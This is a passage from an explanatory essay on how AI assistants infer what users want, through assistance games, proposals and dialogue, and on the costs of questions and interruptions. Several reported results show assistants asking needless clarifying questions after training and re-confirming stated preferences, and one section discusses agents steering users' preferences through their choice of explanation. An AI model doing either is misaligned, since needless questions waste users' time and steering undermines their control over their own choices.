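But the problem is hard because of unusual cases in which the person's behaviour reveals almost nothing about their goal until it is too late to help. Someone walking towards the kitchen or clicking through folders usually reveals their goal quickly. Fern and colleagues therefore studied a simpler setting, in which the assistant offers one piece of help before each step, such as opening a door or showing a shortcut to a folder. The person accepts the help if it suits their goal and otherwise carries on as if it had not been offered.

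In this setting, a myopic rule does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done, weighted by their prior probabilities, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them. On average, the number of offers the person turns down is no greater than the entropy of the prior, which is the assistant's initial uncertainty in bits:

expected rejected offers ≤ −Σ p(g) × log₂ p(g)

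where p(g) is the prior probability of goal g and the sum covers all the goals. With 16 equally likely folders the limit is 4, and with 1,000 it is just under 10. If one folder is much more likely than the others, it is lower still.

To prove this, suppose the person turns down an offer. If the offer suited goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suited goals that hold less than half, then so did the action the person took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable help. That action rules out the goals it doesn't suit, which hold more than half. Each rejection therefore removes at least half of the remaining probability. After n rejections, at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability is left, and this includes the probability of the true goal.

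No other method can do much better in every case. Fern and colleagues describe a problem in which any assistant, however far ahead it looks, must make half as many mistakes as this limit allows. They also work out the penalty for a wrong prior. An assistant that doesn't know which goals are common can treat them all as equally likely and still make no more than log₂(number of goals) mistakes.

The bound depends on unhelpful offers being harmless, as when an assistant opens the wrong door. Buying the wrong ticket does harm, so the bound doesn't justify guessing about flights. It also assumes that the person keeps revealing their goal by working towards it. In the night-train example, the traveller reveals nothing unless the agent asks, which is why looking one step ahead failed there. Fern and colleagues didn't include questions in their experiments, but expected that looking ahead a little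 would be enough to handle them. In their tests, which included two games with human players and a tool for finding folders, the assistants substantially reduced people's effort. Looking further ahead improved the results slightly but required much more computation.

### Reading a move as a message

Teaching can also make a problem easier to solve, if each possible goal has its own signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another and have two left to place, and the human moves next. The human wants either a low shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each misplaced block −1.

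Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, and starts with a 20% belief in the low shape. The human puts a block at the side, which is the only correct move for the low shape and one of two equally good moves for the tall one. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the low shape rises to 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third. The tall shape still has the higher probability, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the human had put a block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side. The human gets the tall shape either way. This happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the low shape is below one-third, however reliably the human chooses the correct move.

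The robot does better with one more round of reasoning. A human who wants the tall shape, and knows how the first robot thinks, should put a block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. A block at the side must therefore come from someone who wants the low shape. A robot that reasons this way builds the right shape every time. The human loses nothing by signalling, since the tall shape can be built equally well in either order.

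Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this extra round gives an optimal solution to the whole game whenever every goal has its own signal and none of the signals penalizes the human. A program can check these conditions and find the solution in time proportional to the number of goals × human actions × robot actions. That is about as fast as planning for a goal the robot already knows.

The conditions are strict, and the paperclip example fails both, because the human has only three possible demonstrations for infinitely many values of θ, and making one of each loses 0.04. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave actions that only partly settle the question to future work. They also assume a human who acts on even the slightest advantage. If we apply their formulas to the block example with the robot's β set to 1, a human with a β of 5 who puts a block at the side raises the robot's belief in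 the low shape from 20% to about 71%. A less reliable human, with a β of 1, raises it to only 31%, and the robot builds the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on this example by calculation, not with people.

### What repeated practice can guarantee

Few jobs meet those conditions, so in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) looked for learning methods that work in any assistance game with a single exchange per round. In each of T rounds, the human sees that round's preferences, θ, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1, and the assistant learns its size. The preferences can change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the assistant does. The players start with no agreed meanings for the human's actions, so they have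 to work them out through practice.

They measure the shortfall, which they call assistance regret, as

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players obtained)

where hindsight determines the best pair. With α set to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, their methods keep the regret to roughly T^(3/4). This grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so in the long run the players earn, on average, at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would earn. If they agree on a code beforehand, so that the human can announce which policy the assistant should switch to, the regret falls to roughly √T.

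No efficient method can guarantee a fraction higher than 63% in every game, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different (RP and NP) are the same. The problem is hard because there are so many pairs of policies. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are already 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can avoid searching through them all because the returns diminish as the assistant's repertoire grows. Each response added is worth less if the assistant already has a good one. The 63% limit applies to the hardest games, so an assistant could do much better in ordinary ones.

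The guarantee is also hard to apply in practice. The human has to follow an algorithm too, recalculating a joint plan from all their past preferences, which no traveller will do. The assistant needs an accurate score after every round, which amounts to asking the user for a rating each time. If each player has five actions, the leading term of the T^(3/4) bound, ignoring its logarithm and constant factor, guarantees nothing for the first two million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the bound's dependence on the number of actions could be tightened. They leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, which is usual when an agent does a job with many steps.

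### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* gives up guarantees so that it can handle larger problems. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has about 10^400. It takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. The human is building a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant can move, place or break blocks, or do nothing, and each change scores 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and -1 if it takes it further away. Some jobs, such as digging the foundations, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

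An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward also depended on the human's moves, which obscured whether the assistant's own had helped. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and training to encourage building, the assistant completed only 7% of the house.

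AssistanceZero, the method after which the paper is named, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It trains a neural network to produce four things from the history of the game:

1. the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
2. a prediction of the human's next action;
3. an estimate of how much reward is still to come;
4. a suggestion for the assistant's next action.

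A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses the predictions to simulate sequences of moves. The network then learns to suggest the moves that the search selected. The assistant represents its belief about the house with 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, rather than listing all 10^400 possible houses. These probabilities leave out some of the connections between blocks.

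This assistant built 27% of the house when working with a simulated human, and reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 200 to 158. Once trained, it did just as well without the search, so the extra computation is needed mainly during training.

The researchers also trained two assistants in ways that resemble the early stages of building a language model. One predicted what the human would do next and did it when confident. The other started the same way, then learned to imitate an expert human helper. Working with a more realistic simulated human, the first built 2% of the house and the second 3%, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The paper includes no comparison with full RLHF, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply because people can't easily judge a single move by the assistant.

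Real people then built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they worked alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. In one case it had made the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

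These results show that an agent can plan around an enormous number of possible preferences, at least when it can divide them into small parts. They don't show when an agent should ask a question, because the assistant had no way to ask one. Every player could also see a complete plan, so there was never any doubt about what counted as a correct block.

*AssistanceZero* proposes using the same approach to train language models. The actions would be the messages in a conversation, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. This could remove RLHF's disincentive to ask clarifying questions. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing faults the user hadn't noticed.

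### Who the robot thinks it is helping

The other main objection is that the robot needs a model of how people behave, and faster methods don't remove that need. A robot with a wrong model can draw false conclusions from honest behaviour, and once it is sure of θ it has no more reason to defer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their use of a coordinator relies on the assumption that a designer could program both players, which is impossible when one of them is a person. Real players would have to settle on compatible policies by themselves.

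Some researchers avoid the problem by training both programs together. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two programs move around a grid collecting objects, and only one is told which kind to collect. By the end of training, the other program, the assistant, inferred the task from its partner's behaviour and then earned nearly all of the reward. But programs that learn together can develop signals that no human would recognise.

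In the block example, with a 20% prior on the low shape, a robot that expects teaching is always right if the human does teach. But if the human acts as if alone, then half the time when they want the tall shape they will put the first block at the side, and the robot will take this as a request for the low one. It would then build the right shape only 60% of the time, while a simpler robot that expects no teaching and always builds the tall shape would be right 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that looks for signals is still preferable, whether or not its model is accurate, because it responds more to what the human does and so gives them more control. That argument is good when the user can learn the robot's conventions over many jobs, but weak when they are using it for the first time.

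*AssistanceZero* compares eight models of the human. Those trained purely to maximise reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those trained only to imitate people made better predictions but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with some planning produced the best assistants, which also worked well with simulated humans they hadn't trained with. The imitation used only 18 recorded sessions from five people, so a useful model may not need much data, at least for a task as regular as building a house.

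A robot can also allow for people acting imperfectly. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how reliably their robot expected the human to act, it did best with an intermediate setting. At one extreme it learned nothing from the demonstration, and at the other too many reward functions fitted it. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the assistant doesn't know a person's biases in advance, so it infers them along with the person's goals. This assistant gave better help than a version that ignored biases.

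All of these models assume that the human knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Its human learns what they like by repeatedly choosing among options, while a robot watches and helps. The robot has to model how the person is learning as well as what they want. A person who chooses well alone doesn't necessarily get the best results with the robot's help. Someone whose choices clearly show how much they enjoyed the last option can do better, because the robot can also learn from how much they enjoyed it.

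## Working out the goal together in dialogue

The person in Chan and colleagues' model learns what they like by trying things. People also learn this by talking to someone who knows the options, such as a travel agent who mentions one flight, sees them hesitate, and mentions another. On the fifth view, an AI agent should work the same way. Its proposals can move the job forward and reveal a preference at the same time, because the user can accept a proposal as part of the work, and their response also shows what they want.

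### A proposal is also a question

Suppose the agent has to book a flight to London. It could ask, "What matters to you?", or it could search first and then ask, "The 7am flight costs 140 pounds and the 11am costs 80. Shall I take the 7am?"

The open question doesn't move the booking forward, but it might prompt the user to mention something the agent hadn't thought of, such as a dog. The user might also say they'd like to leave early, without knowing that this costs an extra £60. The agent then won't know whether an early start is worth that much to them, and since it is about to spend their money, it will probably have to ask again before it pays.

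The proposal includes the prices the user needs to answer. If the user says yes, the booking is settled, and otherwise only one other flight is left to confirm. If the user has to approve the purchase anyway, asking the open question first takes two exchanges, while proposing the early flight takes 1.3 on average, given the usual 70% chance that the user wants it.

The agent also learns more from the reply to the proposal than from a general statement that the user would like to leave early. Suppose the agent thinks that leaving at 7 could be worth anything from nothing to £200 to this user, with every amount equally likely. This fits the 70% prior, since 70% of that range lies above £60. A user almost anywhere in that range could make the general statement, so the agent learns very little from it. A yes to the proposal narrows the range to between £60 and £200. If the price gap on the next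 trip is £90, a yes raises the agent's confidence that the user will want the early flight from 55% to 79%, and a no lowers it to zero.

Proposing options is a slow way to learn what the user wants when the agent has little idea to begin with. If each of 16 flights is equally likely to be the one the user wants, offering them one at a time would take 8.5 proposals on average. Asking four yes-or-no questions that each halve the list, then proposing the flight that remains, would take five exchanges.

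An agent can also offer several options at once. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) values a list by the expected value of the user's favourite option on it. In the original flight example, a list with only the early flight is worth 7.6 and a list with both flights is worth 10. The difference, 2.4, is the value of information from the first section. As long as users pick their true favourite and the agent books it, the best list to offer is also the best question to ask. A third flight at 7.15 for £138 would add almost nothing, because few people who reject the 7am would want it. Checking every possible list takes too long, but an agent can build one by repeatedly adding the option that raises the list's value most. If users choose without mistakes, this list is worth at least 63% as much as the best list of that length.

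Choosing even a two-item list from a large catalogue is hard. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) points out that earlier methods scored every pair, which is impractical in a live conversation about millions of items.

### Reading a request as part of a plan

What a user says can also reveal more than its literal content. Suppose the user says only, "Book me a taxi for 5 a.m. on Tuesday." The request doesn't mention flights, but someone planning to take the 11 a.m. flight would hardly want a taxi that early. Pragmatic inference is working out what people mean by considering why they would choose those words in that situation.

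Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that does this. It assumes that the speaker has a goal, makes a plan for both of them, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the steps. The assistant then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal and plan, given actions and words) ∝ P(goal and plan) × P(actions, given plan) × P(words, given plan)

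where ∝ means "is proportional to". To estimate the last term, the program lists the short commands that could summarise part of the plan, and a language model scores how likely a person would be to put each one in the words the assistant heard. Suppose users planning to take the 7am ask for a 5 a.m. taxi one time in five, and users planning to take the 11am do so one time in a hundred. The request then raises the agent's belief in the early flight from 70% to 98%.

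CLIPS leaves its own actions out of this calculation. If it treated them as part of the speaker's plan, an assistant that hadn't moved yet could conclude that the speaker didn't need help.

Once CLIPS has estimated how likely each goal is, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible. In one puzzle with two red doors, a person asks it to unlock a red door, and it picks the one that leads to two of the gems the person might want. In a simulated house, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that it should fetch three of each.

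Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles and 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the person's true goal.

| | Puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, an early model that could read images | 0.29 | not tested |

A hundred people who tried the puzzles averaged 0.67. Even a perfect method would score below 1, because some requests fit several goals equally well. GPT-4V's result is weak evidence about current models. It also saw only a final still image, while people saw an animation.

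Combining words and actions clearly helped, but the puzzles had only four possible gems, and CLIPS scored every goal on its list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that scoring every goal stops working when there are many more goals and plans. Their model speaker also picks at random which steps to mention, while people tend to leave out what seems obvious. And CLIPS can't ask a question when a request remains unclear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding this ability by planning over beliefs, as in the assistance games in the last section.

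### Deciding together in 2023

An early test of whether language models could hold this kind of conversation came from Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*. Two or more players each know something the others don't, and have to reach a decision by exchanging messages. They try to maximise

reward of the final decision − total cost of the messages

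There are three tasks. In the first, two conference organisers match eight reviewers to eight papers, and each sees about 40% of the scores for how well a reviewer suits a paper. In the second, an assistant who can search a database of sights plans a three-stop outing for a user with ten preferences. In the third, an assistant talks separately to two travellers and finds flights that suit their calendars and arrive at about the same time.

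In the outing task, the assistant's proposals serve as questions about what the user wants. When the assistant suggests an outing, the user sees a score for each stop and for the travel time. Lin and colleagues included these scores because people usually know how they feel about a plan when they see it, even if they couldn't have described their preferences in advance.

Pairs of people achieved about 90% of the maximum reward on the first two tasks and close to 100% on the third. When GPT-3 replaced one member of the pair, in 77 conversations with 13 people, scores were lower and conversations were longer. Human assistants used questions and proposals to narrow down the options. GPT-3's questions were more like "Do you have any other preferences?", and its proposals barely improved on one another. Some of its messages also described flights that didn't exist or failed to address direct requests.

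Much of the gap remained even when GPT-3 didn't have to hold the conversation. Lin and colleagues gave it a complete conversation between two people and asked only for the final proposal. It still did much worse than the people had on the outings task, and it failed at the reviewer-matching task. Later models are far better at searching and calculating. On a similar shopping task, described below, the best of them usually find the right product when they know everything the user wants, but much less often when they have to learn it through conversation.

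### Training a model on where a reply leads

Part of the problem is the way developers train assistants. As the first section explained, scoring one reply at a time favours a confident guess over a useful question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on what happens after each reply. A simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns in several different ways, and the reply earns the average score of those continuations:

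score = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task result might be whether a program passes its tests. The middle term is a penalty that grows with the length of the conversation, at a rate set by λ, up to a maximum of 1. A separate language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1, based on how well the assistant engages the user. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and extra computing.

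In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a program that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never asked for. Another reply asks how the user wants the text split. A judge of helpfulness preferred the program because it looked more thorough. Scoring only the task result gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no program. When Wu and colleagues included the simulated turns that followed, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

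They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. With simulated users, the share of programming problems it solved rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, and its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. Telling the original model to ask questions gave 11.0% and 12.5% respectively. Judged interactivity rose most, but this is weak evidence of better collaboration because the training directly rewarded interactivity.

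Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. They report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. People also finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model instructed to ask questions, which some participants found repetitive. About 57% of people who used CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. Participants rated their own documents, so these ratings measure satisfaction more directly than quality. Some also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

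The gains with real people matter because the training used only simulated users. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* notes that real users write in shorter fragments and change direction more often. But the training also made the model ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On questions it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

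### Goals that change along the way

CollabLLM's simulated users know their goal from the start, like the humans in most assistance games. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to people whose goals develop as they talk. The user has a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink or change, instead of one fixed θ. Someone planning a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the agent satisfies.

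Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for every goal a person might express, so Ma and colleagues approximate them with a method called GOOD. After each exchange, a language model generates possible sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs, giving two wins to the set that seems more likely given the conversation and two losses to the other. In a tie, each set gets one win if both seem likely or one loss if they don't. A set's score is its wins divided by its wins plus losses, so a set that wins three comparisons and loses one scores 6/8, or 0.75. The agent acts on sets with high scores based on enough comparisons, and can discuss the others with the user.

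Ma and colleagues tested this ranking by itself on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates were certain to include the correct answer, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking the model directly found it 56 to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, comparing pairs found the correct answer only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. Careful ranking therefore helps only if someone has already thought of the right goal, and if a user never mentions dairy, the hard part is suggesting that it might matter.

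In tests on grocery shopping, household robots and programming, at least one of two versions of GOOD matched or beat an agent that reread the whole conversation at each step. This evidence is modest because simulated users held most of the conversations, language models scored them, and the better version varied from task to task. GOOD also scored much higher on how easily a judge could trace its actions to the user's goals, but the scoring penalised any agent that didn't display a list of goals. Whatever the scores, a user can read the list and delete a goal such as "no dairy" if the agent misunderstood. Ma and colleagues leave testing this with people to future work.

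### When the user has no preference yet

An agent can keep a perfect record of someone's goals and still fail if the person hasn't formed the ones that matter. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that this is common and that most research overlooks it. For example, a first-time buyer of hiking boots can state a size and a budget but can't say how deep the lugs (the ridges on the sole) should be, because they don't know what lugs are or which ground they suit.

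Their model of the user is based on a distinction from economics. People can state some preferences immediately when asked, such as a price limit. They can form others, such as the cut of a sweater, only by looking at examples. They need an explanation for technical features, such as the difference between two fabrics. Clarifying questions therefore reveal only part of what the user will care about.

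Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin checked this with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference for all ten without help, and different people needed help with different features. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. The study didn't test whether people kept these preferences or whether the preferences led them to a sweater they liked.

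They then built a shopping test, CoShop, with 300 simulated users based on real people who bought clothes or rated films and books. Each user's target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly, but at first the user knows only a few of the features they want. The agent has five turns to talk to the user, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the preferences they have formed so far, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

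Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6% when it had to talk to these users. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions could reveal every preference and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the best overall result, at about 36%. It used all five turns and helped users form more of their preferences in all three categories, while GPT-5.2 often stopped early to search.

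None of the five models regularly explained technical features. They showed examples, but their descriptions mostly covered features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose by ten points, to 46%. A simple change to what the agent said therefore recovered part of the loss without a better model.

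The size of the loss depends partly on how *Beyond expert users* classifies features. The simulated users' purchase histories determine which features they can answer questions about. As a result, all 100 clothes shoppers need to see examples before they can say whether they want something waterproof, and all 100 film viewers need examples to say whether they want martial arts. Most real people could answer without them. The language model that read the agents' questions also identified the features correctly only 74% of the time. Questions therefore probably fail more often in CoShop than they would with real people, but the sweater study and the GATE experiment both support the claim that they sometimes fail. In the GATE experiment, people noticed gaps in their descriptions once they saw real cases.

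### Drafts that help people decide

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to help people form preferences. The paper describes someone who wants an essay about a hard lesson they learned, in a "unique" tone. When asked what kind of unique tone they want, the person can't say. They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realise they want something restrained but still personal.

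The simulated user has a tree of preferences that runs from general to specific. "Includes an animal" might lead to "a pet", which might lead to "a cat". The user can talk only about the preferences they have discovered. They discover the next one when the assistant asks about it directly or shows a draft that contains it. Several drafts about the wrong animals can also lead the user towards the right one. The training rewards the assistant for each new discovery and penalises long replies.

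The table shows how many preferences each version of Llama 3.1 8B helped users discover, on a scale that excludes preferences found by every model or by none.

| | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

CollabLLM did slightly worse than the model it started from, because it mostly asked questions that these users couldn't answer. The test assumes that such questions fail, so this result alone doesn't show that drafts work better for real people. Kim and colleagues also tried DiscoverLLM with CollabLLM's simulated users, who do know what they want, and it did at least as well as the other models.

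Their study with 75 people is less conclusive. Participants wrote a story, poem or essay with DiscoverLLM, an untrained model, or the untrained model with instructions to help them explore. Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, DiscoverLLM's lead over the untrained model is one person. However, DiscoverLLM's users were satisfied earlier in the conversation, and some felt that it had anticipated what they wanted.

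### Time spent talking

The most obvious objection to working out goals in dialogue is that people use an agent to save time. Even the human pairs in Lin and colleagues' tasks took a median of more than eight minutes, which is a long time to spend on one flight. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes an experiment in which a language model played a traveller who gave up when the agent stopped being useful. Past a certain point, more effort from the traveller did not improve the plan.

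Supporters can reply that a short conversation may replace a longer series of corrections. CollabLLM's users finished sooner than those whose assistant just did as they asked. That result comes from writing tasks, where people expect to go through several drafts. For a routine booking, dialogue saves time mainly through proposals the user would have had to approve anyway. Users who have already fully described what they want gain nothing from discussing it, as when GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm things they had just told it.

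### Anchoring on the first proposal

People tend to stay close to the first option they see, an effect known as anchoring. When the agent asks "shall I take the 7am?", some users who would have chosen the 11am will say yes because agreeing is easier than thinking about the choice. Kim and colleagues cite research on a related problem, that people find it hard to move away from a draft that looks finished.

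Anchoring makes a proposal less useful, both for getting the job done and for learning what the user wants. The more careful participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted faulty recommendations 39% of the time. If users who want the cheap flight accept the early one at the same rate, the proposal is worth about 9.1 instead of 10. The agent should then be only 86% sure that a user who says yes wants to leave early, but it may treat the matter as settled. An agent that learns from a series of such answers could become more and more confident in its own first guess.

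In the flight example, the agent can avoid most of this by giving both prices and asking which flight the user would like. That takes no longer than recommending one, and the user's answer still settles the booking. But with hundreds of flights, the agent has to choose which ones to show, and the user can only react to those. Kim and colleagues recommend working in small steps and showing contrasting options before producing anything complete. Their own model did this with only partial success. Some participants found its options "overwhelming" and others found them "a bit standardised". Three similar drafts can also anchor a person as firmly as one.

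### Helping someone decide, or deciding for them

A harder objection is that helping someone form a preference is close to choosing it for them. If a shopper has never heard of lugs, their preference will depend on how the agent explains them. An agent that talks mostly about muddy slopes will sell deeper lugs than one that mentions how lugs feel on a pavement, even when both explanations are true.

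The experiments avoid this problem by design. CoShop fixes the item each user wants before the conversation starts, so the agent can only help them recognise it. DiscoverLLM's users can discover only what is already in their tree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have no initial direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. They also found a clear change of mind in only 4 of the 75 conversations with real people. They take this as support for their assumption that people refine their preferences without reversing them, but anchoring would produce the same pattern.

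One reply is that an agent that knows a feature matters and doesn't mention it influences the purchase as much as one that explains it. A shopper who never learns about lugs, for example, will choose boots by price and colour, and may regret it when walking on a wet hill. This is a good reason to give explanations, but it doesn't determine which explanation to give, and an agent may have its own reasons to prefer one, as a later section discusses.

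Designers could test for this influence by giving two groups of similar shoppers accurate explanations that stress different facts, then comparing their purchases. If the purchases differ widely, the agent's choice of explanation is determining what people buy. Satisfaction scores would not reveal this, because both groups could be equally happy with their boots.

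## What a question costs, and when to ask it

The more burdensome questions are, the stronger the case for acting first rather than settling preferences first. The examples so far have measured the burden of each question with a single number, but it has three parts. The user has to break off from something else and return to it later. They have to read the question, think and reply. The job may also be delayed until they do.

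Whether an agent should send a full questionnaire or guess can depend on how much of each question's penalty comes from interrupting the person and how much from making them answer. In the earlier job with 20 dimensions, each question subtracted 0.2, so a full questionnaire subtracted 4.0, and the agent did better by guessing, which lost 1.5. Suppose 0.15 of each 0.2 comes from the interruption and 0.05 from answering. An agent that asks all 20 questions in one message interrupts once, so the total falls to 0.15 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.15, which is better than guessing. If the interruption accounts for 0.05 and answering for 0.15, the total is 0.05 + 20 × 0.15 = 3.05, and guessing is still better.

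### Being interrupted

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, mostly students, play a personnel manager catching up on email after a holiday. Each answered three sets of 12 emails. During two sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions, either about personnel or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

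| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People who were interrupted worked faster, not counting the time spent on the interruptions themselves, and made no more mistakes, but they found the work more stressful. Mark and colleagues think people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. A designer who measured only speed and errors would have concluded that the questions did no harm.

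By contrast, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, reports that interruptions slowed people down without affecting their stress. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) also note that interruptions typically make people do worse at the task they left.

The difficulty of the question probably explains some of the variation. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) describes an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions increased time and errors only when the interrupting task was complex enough. Longer interruptions are also more disruptive. In an experiment from *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people took 4.2 seconds to resume a sequence of steps after a long interruption and 2.1 seconds after a short one.

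How much an interruption disrupts people also depends on when it comes. Hirsch and colleagues had 48 students make six quick judgements about digits in a fixed order, and sometimes interrupted them for two or four seconds. The students had more trouble resuming when the interruption came before the third judgement than before the second or fourth. Earlier studies they review found that people cope better with an interruption between two steps than in the middle of one. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz, in *Notification, Disruption, and Memory*, found that instant messages were especially disruptive when people were searching quickly through a list.

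These studies used short laboratory tasks, and no participant was supervising an AI agent. They suggest that a simple question asked at a natural break delays the user by a few seconds, while frequent questions can make a working day more tiring. An agent usually can't see when the user reaches a break, but it can leave a question where they will find it.

### Looking it up, asking or carrying on

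*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats the three costs separately. In its model, several agents work for one person, and each lacks one detail it needs to finish. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the detail, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on while the question is pending. In each period, the person is available with probability a and, if available, answers at most one question.

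The aim is to keep the expected total of four charges as low as possible:

- w for each period a job remains unfinished;
- c for each search;
- κ for notifying the person of a question;
- η for the person's time in answering it.

The records may not contain the missing detail. If p is the probability that they do, and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches

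chance that the next search succeeds = p × α × (1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the chance that the detail is in the records, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first k searches fail. Wang and colleagues use p = 0.3 and α = 0.8 in one of their tests, so the first search succeeds 24% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the next search succeeds is 0.048 ÷ 0.76, or 6.3%, and after two it is 1.3%.

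Suppose an agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the person is away. It should search again if

chance of success × (η + w/a) > c

because a successful search saves the person from answering and saves the job an average wait of 1/a periods. If η is 0.5, w is 1 and the person is available a quarter of the time, success saves 4.5. The first search is then worth 1.08, the second 0.28 and the third 0.06. An agent that pays 0.1 per search should search up to twice and then wait, while one that pays 1.5 shouldn't search at all.

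The agent should search longer before asking when notifying the person has a higher cost. In another example from Wang and colleagues, it should ask at once if that cost is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Asking sooner when there is other work to do

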